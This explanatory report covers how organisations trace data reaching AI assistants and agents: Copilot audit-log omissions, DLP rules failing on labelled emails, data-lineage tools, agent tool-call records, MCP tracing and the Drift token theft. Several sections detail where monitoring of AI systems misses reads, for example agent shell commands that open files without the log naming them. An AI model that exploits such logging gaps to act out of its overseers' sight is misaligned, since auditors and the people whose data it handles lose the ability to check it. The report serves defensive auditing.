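Logs record a data flow after it has happened. Sensitivity labels and DLP rules are meant to block some flows in advance, even when the user's own permissions would allow them. John (2026) reports in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that security experts see a real risk behind the joke, because employees often have permission to see much more than expected.

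When a label encrypts a document, Copilot can use the document's contents to answer an employee only if that employee has both the VIEW and EXTRACT rights. An employee with only VIEW can still read the document. However, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* (2025) reported that Copilot could still find and mention protected files through their metadata, such as a title.

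Microsoft introduced DLP rules for Copilot partly to deal with this. An administrator writes a rule that names a label, such as "Confidential", and Copilot must not use the content of any document or email with that label in its answers. According to Microsoft's documentation, the item can still appear among the sources under an answer, so the list can include something Copilot did not read. The Danish authorities could not establish whether the list included everything Copilot used.

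The rule also has gaps that an entry such as "Confidential items excluded" would hide:

- It covers emails sent on or after 1 January 2025, so an older email with the same label is outside it.
- It covers files in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's two storage services, but not calendar invitations.
- DLP does not scan a file that an employee uploads into a prompt.
- A change to the rule can take up to four hours to reach Copilot.

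A newer kind of rule, still in preview, checks prompts for sensitive information such as passport numbers. It can stop Copilot from answering or only from searching the web. This appears to address the risk, described in the Danish assessment, that Copilot sends a citizen's details to Bing. However, the rule checks only the text the employee types, not details Copilot takes from an open document.

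Google's controls are broadly similar. In some editions, administrators can write DLP rules that keep sensitive data from Gemini. Ordinary sharing settings also limit access. According to Google's help page, Gemini cannot open a Drive file if its owner has barred the user from downloading, copying and printing it. An owner who set that restriction years ago to prevent printing may not know that it also blocks Gemini.

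### File reads missing from the Copilot log

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot sometimes used a file in an answer without any record of the file in Microsoft's audit log. He was testing a feature his company was developing that relied on the log, and he reported the fault to Microsoft. According to his account in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, Copilot's behaviour had already changed by 10 July, while Microsoft still listed the report as "reproducing". On 2 August, Microsoft told him that a full fix would follow on 17 August.

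According to heise online's *AI assistant* (2025), Michael Bargury, founder of an AI start-up, had already drawn attention to the fault at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, so it lasted at least a year. Nobody has published a count of the file reads missing from the logs. Korman found the fault by chance, and he argues that other people's ordinary use of Copilot probably left gaps as well.

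Microsoft rated the fault "important", one step below "critical", and did not assign it a CVE, a public identifier used to track security flaws. It first explained that customers did not need to act, and later that only critical flaws in cloud services qualify for a CVE. Korman concedes that the second reason is consistent with Microsoft's policy. On a call on 14 August, Microsoft told him that it had no plans to inform customers.

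Microsoft's first reason was correct about the repair, since customers did not have to install anything. But an organization that had used the log to decide whom a data leak affected, or to show a regulator who had seen a patient's file, needed to reopen that work. It could not know this unless it happened to read Korman's article or the press coverage. The heise online headline claiming that Copilot falsified access logs goes too far, because the reported problem was missing information, not invented entries.

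Office 365 for IT Pros tested the fix a few days after it was made. The new log entry and the separate record in the author's mailbox both listed the files that Copilot had consulted. The test covered one request on one account and provided no evidence about older entries. Korman warns that any organization that used Copilot before 18 August 2025 may have an incomplete log.

File storage records do not fill the gap either. When Copilot reads a file for a user, Microsoft logs a Copilot interaction instead of the event it usually logs when someone opens a file. Korman considers this the right design because the user did not open the file directly. But a file missing from the Copilot entry may therefore be missing from the log altogether.

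### Missing records of changes to agents

In *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), Datadog, which sells monitoring software, describes a different kind of gap in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Its researchers had noticed that some changes to an agent's settings were not logged, so they created a test agent, carried out actions that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged, and waited 24 hours. The log was missing several administrative actions related to sharing and publishing agents, how users sign in to them, and the agents' own logging.

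These settings decide who can reach an agent and, through it, the agent's data. Without the log entries, an office might know that an agent is open to more people than it should be, but not when the settings changed or who changed them. Its inventory would then lack the date on which a possible data flow began.

Datadog first confirmed the gaps on 29 August 2025, but they may be older. It reported them on 2 September. Microsoft rated the problem "important" and fixed it in early October. Datadog confirmed in mid-October that the four event types it had reported were in the log, but found in November that two were missing again. After further exchanges, Microsoft replied in March 2026 that its engineers could not reproduce the problem, but Datadog still found that the two types appeared only occasionally or not at all.

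The published timeline lists many messages between Datadog and Microsoft, but no notice to customers. Datadog had also reported a fifth type of event, which Microsoft said was working as intended, and Microsoft changed its documentation to match. Microsoft may well have been right about that event, but anyone who had copied the old documentation into an inventory would have listed a record that did not exist in the form described.

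The gap's return matters more than its first appearance. Someone who tested the log in October and marked it verified would have been correct for only a few weeks, and the log would not have shown the change.

### Labelled emails in Copilot's answers

The fault that Microsoft tracked as CW1226324 affected the data loss prevention (DLP) rules rather than the log. Copilot Chat, the chat window of Microsoft 365 Copilot, summarised emails labelled confidential even though customers' rules excluded them. Customers first reported this on 21 January 2026. Microsoft published an advisory on 3 February and announced on 10 February that it was distributing a fix. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) quotes the advisory as saying that a "code issue" let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels.

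Inboxes appeared to be unaffected, but some messages that employees had received may still have been exposed. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) points out that a sent reply presumably included the thread below it.

Nobody outside Microsoft knows when the fault began. Office 365 for IT Pros asked for a post-incident report explaining whether the error had always existed or came with a later change. The DLP rule became generally available at the end of June 2025, so if the error was there from the start, it lasted more than seven months. Microsoft has not disclosed how many customers it affected, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*.

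Customers were better informed than in 2025, because Microsoft published an advisory and contacted some of those affected to check the fix. But an advisory helps only people who read it. A writer at Office 365 for IT Pros, who covers Microsoft 365 for a living, learned from a reader's comment that his account was affected.

He then sent himself a labelled email about an invented project and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content. His account had already received the fix by then, so the test showed that the rule worked after the fix, but not whether it had worked in the weeks before.

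#### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft told Windows Report that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren’t already authorized to see". It said that access controls and data protection policies had remained intact, but that Copilot had not behaved as intended, since it is designed to exclude protected content.

The first part of the reply is probably right. The emails were in the employees' own folders, and a colleague without access to a mailbox would not have seen its contents through Copilot. For customers that use Microsoft's cloud for email, Microsoft already stored the messages, so the fault did not necessarily give the text to another company.

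But the reply concerns which people could see the emails. An organization that writes a DLP rule for Copilot already accepts that its employees can read their own mail, and wants to keep the text away from the AI service. The statement that Copilot could return content from labelled emails therefore amounts to an admission that the text had reached the service. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026) also distinguishes the user's authority to read the mail from the AI's authority to process it.

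Saying that the policies remained intact is also misleading for anyone tracking which data reaches Copilot, because Copilot did not apply the unchanged settings to two folders. During those weeks, an inventory entry that read "confidential email: excluded from Copilot by DLP" would have matched the settings but not what Copilot received.

Some of the labelled text could also have gone to Anthropic's servers, because Microsoft was turning on Anthropic's models by default for most commercial customers outside Europe in the same weeks. Customers could have checked this in the audit log, which should list the emails, their labels and the model's maker for each request. But under the default retention period, the entries for 21 January to 10 February expired between about 20 July and 9 August 2026.

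### A second source for the log

People outside Microsoft noticed each of these faults because they could compare Copilot's behaviour with something they already knew. Korman knew which file he had asked about, Datadog's researchers knew which settings they had changed, and the customers knew which emails carried a label. An administrator who read only the audit log would have had little reason to suspect the first two faults, because a log with missing entries usually looks the same as a log from a period with little activity.

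An inventory based on a log written by the system under examination needs a second source that does not depend on the same software. Office 365 for IT Pros names two other records of Copilot requests, the copies in users' mailboxes and an interface that lets programs retrieve the interaction history. Comparing them with the log takes little effort and could expose a fault in one of the three. But Microsoft produces all three, and a file that Copilot fails to report may be missing from every one.

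Google's separate Drive log allows a similar check. A Gemini summary without any matching file or email event would be a reason to investigate, but this check is similarly limited because Google produces both sets of records.

The captures from the test laptop are independent of the vendor's logs, so a technician can use them to check whether each captured request has a matching log entry. To check the log's list of opened files, the technician needs requests for which the correct list is known in advance, such as tests with planted files. The office usually has no independent evidence of which files Copilot opened for ordinary employees' requests. Agents make the log harder to check because one request can lead to many tool calls, each of which needs its own record.

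None of the three reports describes a log entry for a file that Copilot never touched, so an entry is fairly good evidence that Copilot tried to open the file, and the status and policy fields show whether it succeeded. A missing entry is much weaker evidence that Copilot did not try. If a colleague's inventory states that no medical letters went to Copilot because the log contains none, the reader should ask which dates the search covered, whether Microsoft still had the entries for those dates, and whether anyone had tested the log during that period.

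## Tracing data with lineage tools

An entry in Copilot's audit log shows which files Copilot opened. If an HR officer exported one of those files from the personnel database a month earlier, the entry doesn't show that. To connect the two events, an investigator needs the file's history, called its data lineage.

Lineage tools store this history as a graph. Its nodes are datasets, files or single fields, and its edges are the operations that moved data between them, such as a query, an export or a copy. An investigator can follow the edges forward from the personnel table to list everything that may contain its data, or backward from a document to find its sources.

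Table-level lineage shows only that a staffing report uses the personnel table, while column-level lineage also shows whether the report uses salaries or just names. An office that lets an AI assistant read the report needs column-level lineage, because with table-level lineage every report that uses the table looks equally sensitive.

### Reading queries and scripts

Programs usually move data between database tables with SQL queries, which name the tables and columns to read. Software can therefore work out much of the lineage from the text of the queries, without running them or opening the data.

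*LINEAGEX* (Zhang, Miao and Wang, 2025) describes a tool that traces the columns of a query's result back to their source tables. It converts each query into a tree, with the source tables at the leaves and the result at the root, and works from the leaves to the root. At each source table it adds the columns to a list of candidates, and at each join or filter it notes the columns the query mentions there. At the root it links each result column to the candidates that supply its values.

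A query can reveal personal data from columns that it uses but doesn't copy into its result. For example, a query might list the names of all employees whose absence code is "sick". The code doesn't appear in the result, but anyone who reads the list learns it. Zhang and colleagues therefore count a column as part of the lineage if changing it could change the result.

Lineage tools often make errors on queries that select all columns of a table without naming them. In an example with three short queries, the open-source tool SQLLineage listed four extra columns for one derived table and omitted four from another. LineageX postpones such a query until it has processed the queries that define the table. Zhang and colleagues present LineageX as a demonstration and do not measure its accuracy.

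Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026), in *DataTrace*, tested the accuracy of the open-source parser SQLGlot because they needed reliable lineage for a benchmark. They changed the values in one source column, reran the real queries and observed which result columns changed. Across 13 projects, the parser found 904 of the 958 dependencies (94.4%) and reported no false ones.

The parser omits by design another 225 cases, in which a column affected the totals only by determining how the query joined or grouped rows. They still appear in the table-level lineage. Counting them as misses would lower the share found to 76%. These cases matter to an office that publishes sick days per team, since readers can infer a good deal about both members from the total for a team of two.

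Lineage is harder to trace in scripts that mix several languages. In *Schema Lineage Extraction at Scale*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 12 language models on 50 of Microsoft's internal business scripts, written in SQL, Python and C#. Experts had recorded the correct lineage for 1,700 output columns. Each model scored from 0 to 1 on each column, with 0 if it got the column's sources wrong and partial credit for the rest of the answer otherwise.

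The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 0.418 with instructions alone and 0.767 when the prompt also included an example with an expert's reasoning. Scores were generally lower on more complex scripts. Newer models would probably do better, but an organization using one to document its scripts would still need to check a sample by hand to know how far to trust the result.

### Events from running jobs

Parsing a query shows only a possible data flow, because the query may never have been run. The software that runs queries can show actual flows by reporting each run. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes OpenLineage as the dominant open standard for these reports and adds that access-control software can use the resulting graph of data flows to pass sensitivity labels from a source to everything derived from it.

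OpenLineage's *Object Model* defines a job as a piece of work, such as a script that rebuilds a table every night, and a run as one execution of that job. The software normally sends one message when a run starts and another when it finishes. Each message includes a time and can name the datasets the job read and wrote. A server collects the messages and links two jobs into a path when one writes a table that the other reads.

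The simplest way to draw the edges is to link everything a job read to everything it wrote, but this can create edges where no data flowed. OpenLineage's *Lineage Job Facet* gives the example of a job that reads customers and orders and writes a separate summary of each. This method produces four edges, but only two are real. A newer optional field lets the software record the actual sources of each output.

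Missing edges are the larger problem for anyone looking for data that reached an AI service. Apache Airflow is a widely used scheduler that runs the vast majority of Slack's data pipelines, and its *Troubleshooting* page lists several causes. Airflow treats a task that runs custom Python code, or a packaged program in a container, as a "black box", so the event it sends may lack inputs and outputs. When Airflow hands a job to an outside system, it often gets back only whether the job succeeded. It also stops trying to extract lineage after ten seconds by default, and an administrator can switch off events for selected tasks.

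A developer's nightly script that sends personnel records to a model provider could therefore appear in the lineage graph as a successful job with no inputs or outputs. Airflow's documentation describes remedies for most of these gaps, such as using its standard connections inside custom code, but somebody has to apply them to each task.

Commercial platforms have similar limits. Databricks, which sells a data platform for businesses, states that its lineage tables record only some reads and writes because it cannot always capture lineage. By default the tables go back 395 days, though customers can look up older lineage elsewhere in the product. Databricks' *Lineage in Unity Catalog* adds that the platform does not trace columns through customer-written functions.

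No vendor appears to publish the share of an organization's data flows that its product finds. In *Understand your data journey with end-to-end lineage*, IBM advertises its code-based method as more accurate than manual work. The claim is plausible, since manual lineage is often kept in outdated spreadsheets, but it doesn't help a buyer estimate how many flows the product misses.

### Copies and fingerprints

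When someone exports a table to a spreadsheet, the file leaves the systems that parse queries and send events. Atlan's *Databricks Data Lineage*, a guide from a company that sells data catalogues, lists manual exports and CSV downloads among the things Databricks does not capture and recommends documenting them separately.

Security software on a laptop can trace data by recording when a user copies a file to a USB stick, uploads it in a browser or pastes text from it into a web page. Some products also track where copied text came from, so a paragraph pasted from a personnel spreadsheet into a chatbot still counts as personnel data.

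This tracking, usually called endpoint tracking, covers only devices the organization manages. Netwrix points out that Microsoft's version works only on enrolled devices and has gaps on macOS. Microsoft's scanner for office file servers runs on a schedule, so a user can copy a sensitive file before the next scan. Netwrix competes with Microsoft and has a commercial reason to stress these gaps, but an administrator can check most of them in a few minutes. Nobody seems to have published an independent test of how many copies endpoint tracking catches.

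Fingerprint matching compares content instead. In the version that Microsoft's *Implement document fingerprinting* describes, an administrator uploads a standard form, such as a blank application for sick leave. The software stores a fingerprint of the form's word patterns and looks for the same patterns in other files. The form needs at least 256 characters of text for reliable matches.

A completed or edited form differs from the blank one, so the administrator can choose how much of the text must match. An older version of the guidance gives a range from 30% to 90%. Lowering the threshold catches more altered copies but raises more false alarms. Microsoft warns that even a new footer or file format can prevent a 100% match. The method also fails for files that are password-protected, contain only images, exceed 4 MB or lack part of the form's text.

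Fingerprints work better for forms than for tables, because a list of 400 employees contains little fixed text besides its column headings. A match shows only that two files resemble each other, so an investigator still has to find out who made the copy, when, and from which original.

### A path in five steps

Suppose the hypothetical municipality loads staff data from its payroll system into a personnel table every night. An HR officer exports the table to a spreadsheet to plan cover for absent staff and saves it in a shared folder that all managers can open. A month later, a manager asks Copilot why building permits are late, and Copilot retrieves the spreadsheet. The manager then pastes Copilot's summary into an email to a contractor.

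| Step | Where a record may exist | Where the record usually breaks |
|---|---|---|
| A nightly job fills the personnel table | Lineage events, or the parsed query | A custom script reports no inputs or outputs |
| The HR officer exports a spreadsheet | Database query log, endpoint tracking on her laptop | The database log does not name the file, or nobody enrolled the laptop |
| She saves it in a shared folder | Log of the storage service | The log names a new file without linking it to the table |
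| Copilot retrieves the spreadsheet | Copilot's entry in the audit log | The entry omits the passages and expires after 180 days by default |
| The manager emails the summary | Mail log, and the stored Copilot answer | Nothing links the text of the email to the spreadsheet |

Each step probably leaves a trace, but the traces are in different systems that use different identifiers. The database log records an account and a table, the storage log records a file, and the mail log records a message, so an investigator has to match them by user and time. If the HR officer exported three tables that afternoon and renamed the files, matching may fail even though every system logged its part. A step counts as recorded only if someone can connect its trace to the next one.

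If the municipality records each of the five steps 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, it records the whole path 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). A report could truthfully state that 90% of steps are recorded even though 41% of paths have at least one gap. To record the whole path 90% of the time, the municipality would need to record each step about 98% of the time.

The failures are unlikely to be independent, because an unmanaged laptop, for example, can hide both the export and a later copy. If each step is recorded 90% of the time, between 50% and 90% of paths must be complete. The share is 90% if all the gaps fall on the same tenth of paths, and 50% if no path has more than one gap.

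The steps are also unlikely to be recorded at equal rates. If the export is recorded only 30% of the time and each of the other four steps 90%, the whole path is recorded about 20% of the time. Improving the other four to 99% raises this to 29%, while improving the export alone to 60% raises it to 39%. Money spent on the weakest step usually helps most, and here that step is probably one that a person does by hand.

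An investigator could also ask an AI agent to follow the path. Kwok and colleagues built their benchmark to test a related skill, finding the source of a database error from its visible effects. Seven commercial models named the correct cause in 48% of cases on average. In about 18% of correct answers, the model had inspected less than half of the evidence the researchers expected, though it may sometimes have taken another valid route. In a separate breakdown, GPT-5 did worse on longer paths, finding 88% of causes one step away and 67% of those three steps away. The models had a graph to work with, but the municipality's investigator would first have to assemble one from five logs.

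### Summaries that share no words with their source

The email is the hardest step to connect. Suppose the spreadsheet contains the row "Holm, M.; sick leave; 12-10-2026; 31-01-2027", and Copilot's summary for the manager reads "Expect permits to be late until February, because Marta is ill." The two texts share no words, so a fingerprint would not match them, and a rule that looks for identity numbers would not flag the summary either. The contractor has still learned something about a named employee's health, which European law protects more strictly than most personal data.

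Software can also compare texts by meaning, as Copilot's own semantic index does. This might link the email to the spreadsheet, but it might equally link it to the minutes of a staff meeting or to Marta's automatic reply, because several documents can contain the same fact and a paraphrase doesn't show which one supplied it. A distinctive detail helps. If only the spreadsheet contained the end date, the word "February" would be fairly good evidence that the spreadsheet was the source.

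Generated text can also combine sources. Copilot might have found Marta's absence in the spreadsheet and the permit backlog in a planning report, and inferred the connection itself. No file would then contain the sentence in the email, even in different words.

The cautious solution is to record every file that Copilot opened for the answer as a possible source. If it opened six, the graph gets six edges, even if only two affected the text. OpenLineage's field for an output's actual sources doesn't solve this, because neither the user nor the administrator knows which file supplied which sentence. If a colleague then asks Copilot to summarise the email together with ten others, the new text inherits all their possible sources. After a few rounds, the graph would link most documents to most others. If the logs were complete, it would rarely miss a source, but it would be little help in deciding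 which documents are sensitive.

### Meta's attempt to trace its own data

The strongest test of lineage comes from Meta, which owns Facebook, because it writes its own software and can change it to record whatever it needs. In 2021, privacy engineers on Facebook's advertising team described the company's inability to trace its user data in an internal document, whose contents Vice published the following year. The engineers compared the data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake. They wrote that the company could not confidently make promises such as "we will not use X data for Y purpose", although regulators expected such promises.

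Facebook replied that the document did not show the company was breaking the law, because it did not describe the company's extensive processes and controls. Its representatives conceded that Facebook did not have technical control over every piece of data at the time. They pointed out that some data already carried a flag recording that the user had opted out of its use for advertising.

Testimony in a lawsuit over the Cambridge Analytica scandal supports the engineers' account. The Intercept (2022) reports that a court-appointed official asked two Facebook engineers for a diagram of where one subsystem stored its data. One replied that the company produced few such documents and that the code was often "its own design document". According to Vice's *Facebook Engineers Admit They Don't Know What They Do With Your Data*, he doubted that any single person could say where personal data was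 stored across the 55 subsystems in question.

#### How Meta's lineage system works

Meta (2025) describes a lineage system, using the religious views that people enter in Facebook Dating as an example. Before it could trace anything, Meta had to list its tables, web addresses, AI models and other assets, describe their structure and label their content. Doing this for millions of assets took several years. In a post on that work, Meta (2025) acknowledges that its early automatic classification had problems with accuracy and timeliness.

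Meta then collects edges in several ways. One set of tools analyses the code to work out where data could go. These tools also report flows through code that never runs, so Meta added "Privacy Probes", which observe real requests. For a sample of requests, a probe compares the incoming data with the data that the software writes to a log or database.

If a user enters "Atheist" and the same word appears in the log, the probe records an exact match. If "Buddhist" appears inside a longer record, that also counts as strong evidence of a flow. In Meta's third example, a user enters two religions and the log receives only "count: 2". The probe finds no match, so it marks the possible flow as low-confidence and keeps it for human reviewers. Copilot's sentence about Marta would also produce no match.

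Meta traces data through its warehouse by logging and parsing SQL queries. For AI, it reads the configuration of training jobs, which shows, for instance, that a model for recommending matches was trained on a table containing religion data. This identifies the data that went into the model, but not what someone could learn from its output.

A developer tracing religion data starts from its source and follows the graph until the tool reaches low-confidence flows. The developer keeps or rejects each one and continues from those that remain. Rejecting a node also removes everything downstream of it, which saves a great deal of work, but one wrong rejection could hide a whole branch. Meta adds separate controls on data use as a safeguard.

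Meta first asked the teams behind its systems to report their own lineage, and progress was slow. It then built lineage collection into programming libraries that the teams could use in many systems. Smaller organizations also seem likely to make slow progress if they rely on teams to report lineage, because busy people rarely document data flows voluntarily.

#### What the numbers cover

*Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis* (Jha and Aydin, 2026) reports that Meta's lineage system processes billions of edges across the company's web, warehouse and AI systems. A machine-written summary of *Unified Lineage System* (Jacques-Silva, Kalyvianaki and colleagues, 2025) mentions more than 100 uses and an adjustable balance between missing real flows and reporting false ones. Meta has also extended its tracking and privacy controls to generative AI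 products such as its smart glasses, according to InfoQ's *Data Lineage*.

Meta wrote in 2025 that measuring coverage had improved the system, but it gave no figure for coverage or accuracy, so readers can't tell how many flows are missing from its graph of billions of edges. Its example used data from Dating, while the 2021 document came from the advertising team, so the 2025 description doesn't establish that Meta solved the problem its engineers complained about. It does suggest that a company can trace much more of its data if it spends years on the work and controls the code at both ends of a flow.

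### What a customer can trace

The municipality controls the code at one end at most. Tracing the manager's request as Meta would requires one probe where Copilot reads the spreadsheet and another where it passes text to the model, both inside Microsoft's systems. Microsoft's audit log substitutes for the first probe, but the customer has no substitute for the second.

Microsoft could supply more of this lineage itself. OpenLineage defines a job broadly enough to include generating a model's answer, with the retrieved files as inputs and the answer as output. If Microsoft sent an OpenLineage event for each request, the municipality could join it to events from its own databases instead of matching separate logs by user and time. The municipality would still depend on Microsoft to report the inputs correctly, and Korman's missing file reads would have left the same gaps in the lineage graph.

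The municipality can do much better in its own systems. It can parse its database queries, require scheduled jobs to report their inputs and outputs, and enrol its laptops. It could also replace the HR officer's manual export with a scheduled job that writes the spreadsheet to a known folder. The job would then produce an event linking the file to the personnel table, so an investigator who found the spreadsheet in Copilot's log could trace it to its source. Copying the file to another folder under a new name would break the link again.

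## Recording what AI agents read and send

Nobody can describe an AI agent's data flows before it first runs, because a model chooses the steps while the agent is working. This is possible for a scheduled job that exports the personnel table, because the job reads the same data every night and writes it to the same folder.

Most agents work in a loop. The software sends the model the user's request and a list of tools for tasks such as searching a mailbox or opening a file. The model replies with the name of a tool to use. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. Whatever the agent reads this way goes to the company that runs the model, and each result can change what the agent reads next.

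*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) examined which tasks in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated jobs for agents, could be completed with one fixed series of tool calls whatever the data contained. No such series existed for 5% of the office tasks, 10% of the travel tasks and more than 40% of the tasks in banking and in the chat service Slack. One task without a fixed series is to check the latest emails for a meeting request and create an appointment if there is one. Even a fixed series doesn't determine which data the agent will use, since "the latest emails" are different every day.

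Agents can also change things and send data. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis of 177,436 agent tools, in which tools that change something, rather than just look something up, rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. Through connectors and delegated access, an agent can make these changes with its user's rights. It can also pass data to another agent. If the clerk's agent asks a haulage company's agent for a new delivery date and includes part of the contract, the clerk's office can record what its agent sent but can't see what the other agent does with it.

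### What the record should contain

For the clerk's late delivery, a record that someone else could check would have at least these parts:

| Part | Entry for the late delivery |
|---|---|
| Agent | Name and version of the purchasing assistant, and the model that answered |
| Responsible people | The clerk who set the task, and the manager who answers for the agent |
| Permissions | Read the clerk's mail and shared folders, query the order system, send mail as the clerk |
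| Tool calls | Each search, file read and query, with its time, input and result |
| Outside recipients | The company that runs the model, the supplier, and any search engine or other agent |

The entries also have to be linked to each other. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a tool history may show that an agent sent a message, but not who authorized the recipient, which policy allowed the message or whether it contained private data. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on agent records, recommends linking each tool's sources, inputs and outputs to whatever later used them. Many logs, however, are only chronological lists. *AgentTrails* (2026) describes software that infers the links from such lists, but there is no benchmark with known correct answers to measure how often such software is right.

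When one agent delegates to another, the log has to follow the task across both. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives sample code for such a log, with fields for the calling and receiving agents, the permissions used, the outcome, and identifiers that tie each subtask to the one that started it. The sample has no field for the data sent with the request, so it would show that the clerk's agent contacted the haulage company but not that it sent the contract. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the layer that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping such records coherent across organizations. It is clear who that operator is when one company runs all the agents, but there may not be one when two companies' agents write to each other directly.

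A log of every input and output would be a second copy of the organization's most sensitive data. *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that such a log can expose private records to developers and auditors who don't need them. A reasonable compromise is to log the identifier and version of each item the agent reads, and the full text only of what it sends outside the organization.

### Registries and agent identities

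In November 2025, Microsoft (2025) introduced Agent 365, a product for managing agents, and said organizations should start with a registry that acts as a "single source of truth". Microsoft's documentation describes it as an inventory of all agents in the organization, including those from other companies. An administrator with the AI Reader role can view it without a special licence.

However, after creating the template for an agent's identity, which Microsoft calls a blueprint, a developer has to register it separately, and Microsoft warns that some older blueprints may not appear. A script that an employee wrote isn't registered automatically either. Microsoft's *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* (2026) announced that the company would retire the old registration interface on 15 June and that agents nobody had re-registered by then would stop working.

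An agent identity is an account for the agent itself in Entra, Microsoft's sign-in system. According to Microsoft, it helps investigators distinguish the agent's actions from the clerk's, and administrators can assign each agent a sponsor and a manager. Entra's admin site lists only agents with such an identity, so an inventory copied from that list can miss agents that appear in Agent 365.

Together, the registry and the identities can identify the agent, the people responsible for it and many of its permissions, but not what it read. The user's identity can be missing too. Datadog notes that Microsoft logs a Copilot interaction only if the user has signed in, so anonymous use of a Copilot Studio agent doesn't produce that log entry.

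### Traces and the Model Context Protocol

Traces can record an agent's tool calls. A trace is a set of timed steps, each linked to the step that started it. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for traces, has conventions for recording AI agents' model calls and tool runs. According to Greptime (2026), a software vendor, these conventions were still in development in May and had no public date for a stable version. Two products may therefore use different names for the same thing, and an update may change those names.

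A trace may also lack the text sent to the model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes recording this chat history "opt-in", so software leaves it out unless someone turns recording on. This protects privacy, but if nobody turned it on before an incident, an office can't recover the text from the trace afterward. TinyFish adds that the fields for an agent's identifier, name and version identify the software that ran, but an auditor also needs to know who authorized it to act and under what limits.

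The Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which many agents reach other systems, changed in July in ways that both help and hinder record-keeping. Requests sent over the web now carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway between the agent and the tools can allow or block a request without reading its contents (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Servers reject requests whose header and contents don't match. A gateway that logs only headers would record that the agent used "search", but usually not the search terms.

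The new version also documents standard names for trace identifiers. According to Model Context Protocol, one trace can follow a tool call from the application through the MCP server to whatever that server calls next, if every program passes the identifiers on. The trace ends at the first program that doesn't. These identifiers matter more now because the protocol has removed session identifiers, which a server could have used to group the calls from one piece of work (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026).

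Other parts of the standard provide weak evidence. Client programs "should" identify themselves in each request but don't have to, and they can enter any name. The maintainers have deprecated MCP's own logging feature, which will keep working for at least twelve months, and direct developers to OpenTelemetry or a program's ordinary error output. An office that uses another company's MCP server will then probably depend on that company for a record of what the server did. According to Model Context Protocol, the tools a server offers can also vary with the caller's permissions, so an administrator who lists them from her own account may see different tools from those the agent can use.

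Even a complete log of tool calls may not record every read. Many agents can run shell commands, and a single command can search a thousand files and return one line. The log would contain the command but not the names of the files. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) points out that a command can even read a file without exposing its contents to the agent, so the conversation with the model doesn't show the read.

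### One missing read among 240,000 items

Suppose the clerk's agent can reach 40,000 messages and 200,000 files, and reads 12 of these items while handling the late delivery, but the log lists only 11. Even an investigator who knows there were 12 reads can't tell which of the other 239,989 items is missing from the log. If nobody knows the number of reads, the log looks complete.

The agent was looking for something about a supplier, so the missing item probably isn't a medical letter. But if 600 of the 240,000 items contain health data, the office can't tell any of the people concerned that the agent definitely didn't read their data. And because the software normally sends each result to the model, the company that runs the model probably received the missing item too, without any record of the disclosure.

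Other records can shorten the list of candidates. If the agent could open only items that its searches had returned, and the log kept those 90 results, 79 candidates would remain. The order system and the file store may also have their own logs of the task. Permissions help most because they limit the candidates however bad the log is. If the agent could reach only a purchasing folder with 300 items, there would be 289 candidates, and none would be a medical letter if the folder held none.

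### The theft of Drift's access tokens

In August 2025, hundreds of organizations had to work out what an AI integration could reach after intruders had used its access. Salesloft, a sales software company, offered a chat agent called Drift that companies placed on their websites. Many of these companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, and Drift held a token for each connection. Salesloft confirmed that intruders had been in its development platform between March and June 2025 and had stolen tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, an alert from the law firm McDermott.

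Between 8 and 18 August, the intruders used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's advisory on the case (Larsen, Lin et al., 2025), includes some of their queries. The intruders first counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then fetched records, including up to 10,000 support cases in one query. They searched the results for passwords and access keys to other services. The thefts didn't depend on a vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform or a mistake by the AI model.

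Google's advisory did not say how many victims there were. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* reports that hundreds of Salesforce customer accounts were affected, and CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* reports that up to 700 Salesloft customers were.

Customers learned the extent of the problem in stages. According to Krebs on Security (2025), Salesloft asked them on 20 August to renew the connection between Drift and Salesforce but didn't say that anyone had stolen tokens. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens the same day. On 26 August, Google reported in an advisory that Salesloft had indicated customers without a Salesforce connection were unaffected. Two days later, Google advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised,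 because the intruders had also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. A customer that had connected Drift only to its email could have believed for two days that it was safe.

To find out what they had lost, customers had to list every application connected in Drift's settings, then search each application's logs for the intruders' network addresses. They also had to review the queries made through Drift's connection and ask Salesforce for the exact queries. The intruders had deleted their query jobs, but the logs survived.

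An organization with a list of Drift's connections and permissions could have skipped the first step. A trace of the agent's own work would have helped much less, because someone with a stolen token can query Salesforce without involving the agent, and the trace would miss those queries. The logs of the system that held the data captured the theft.

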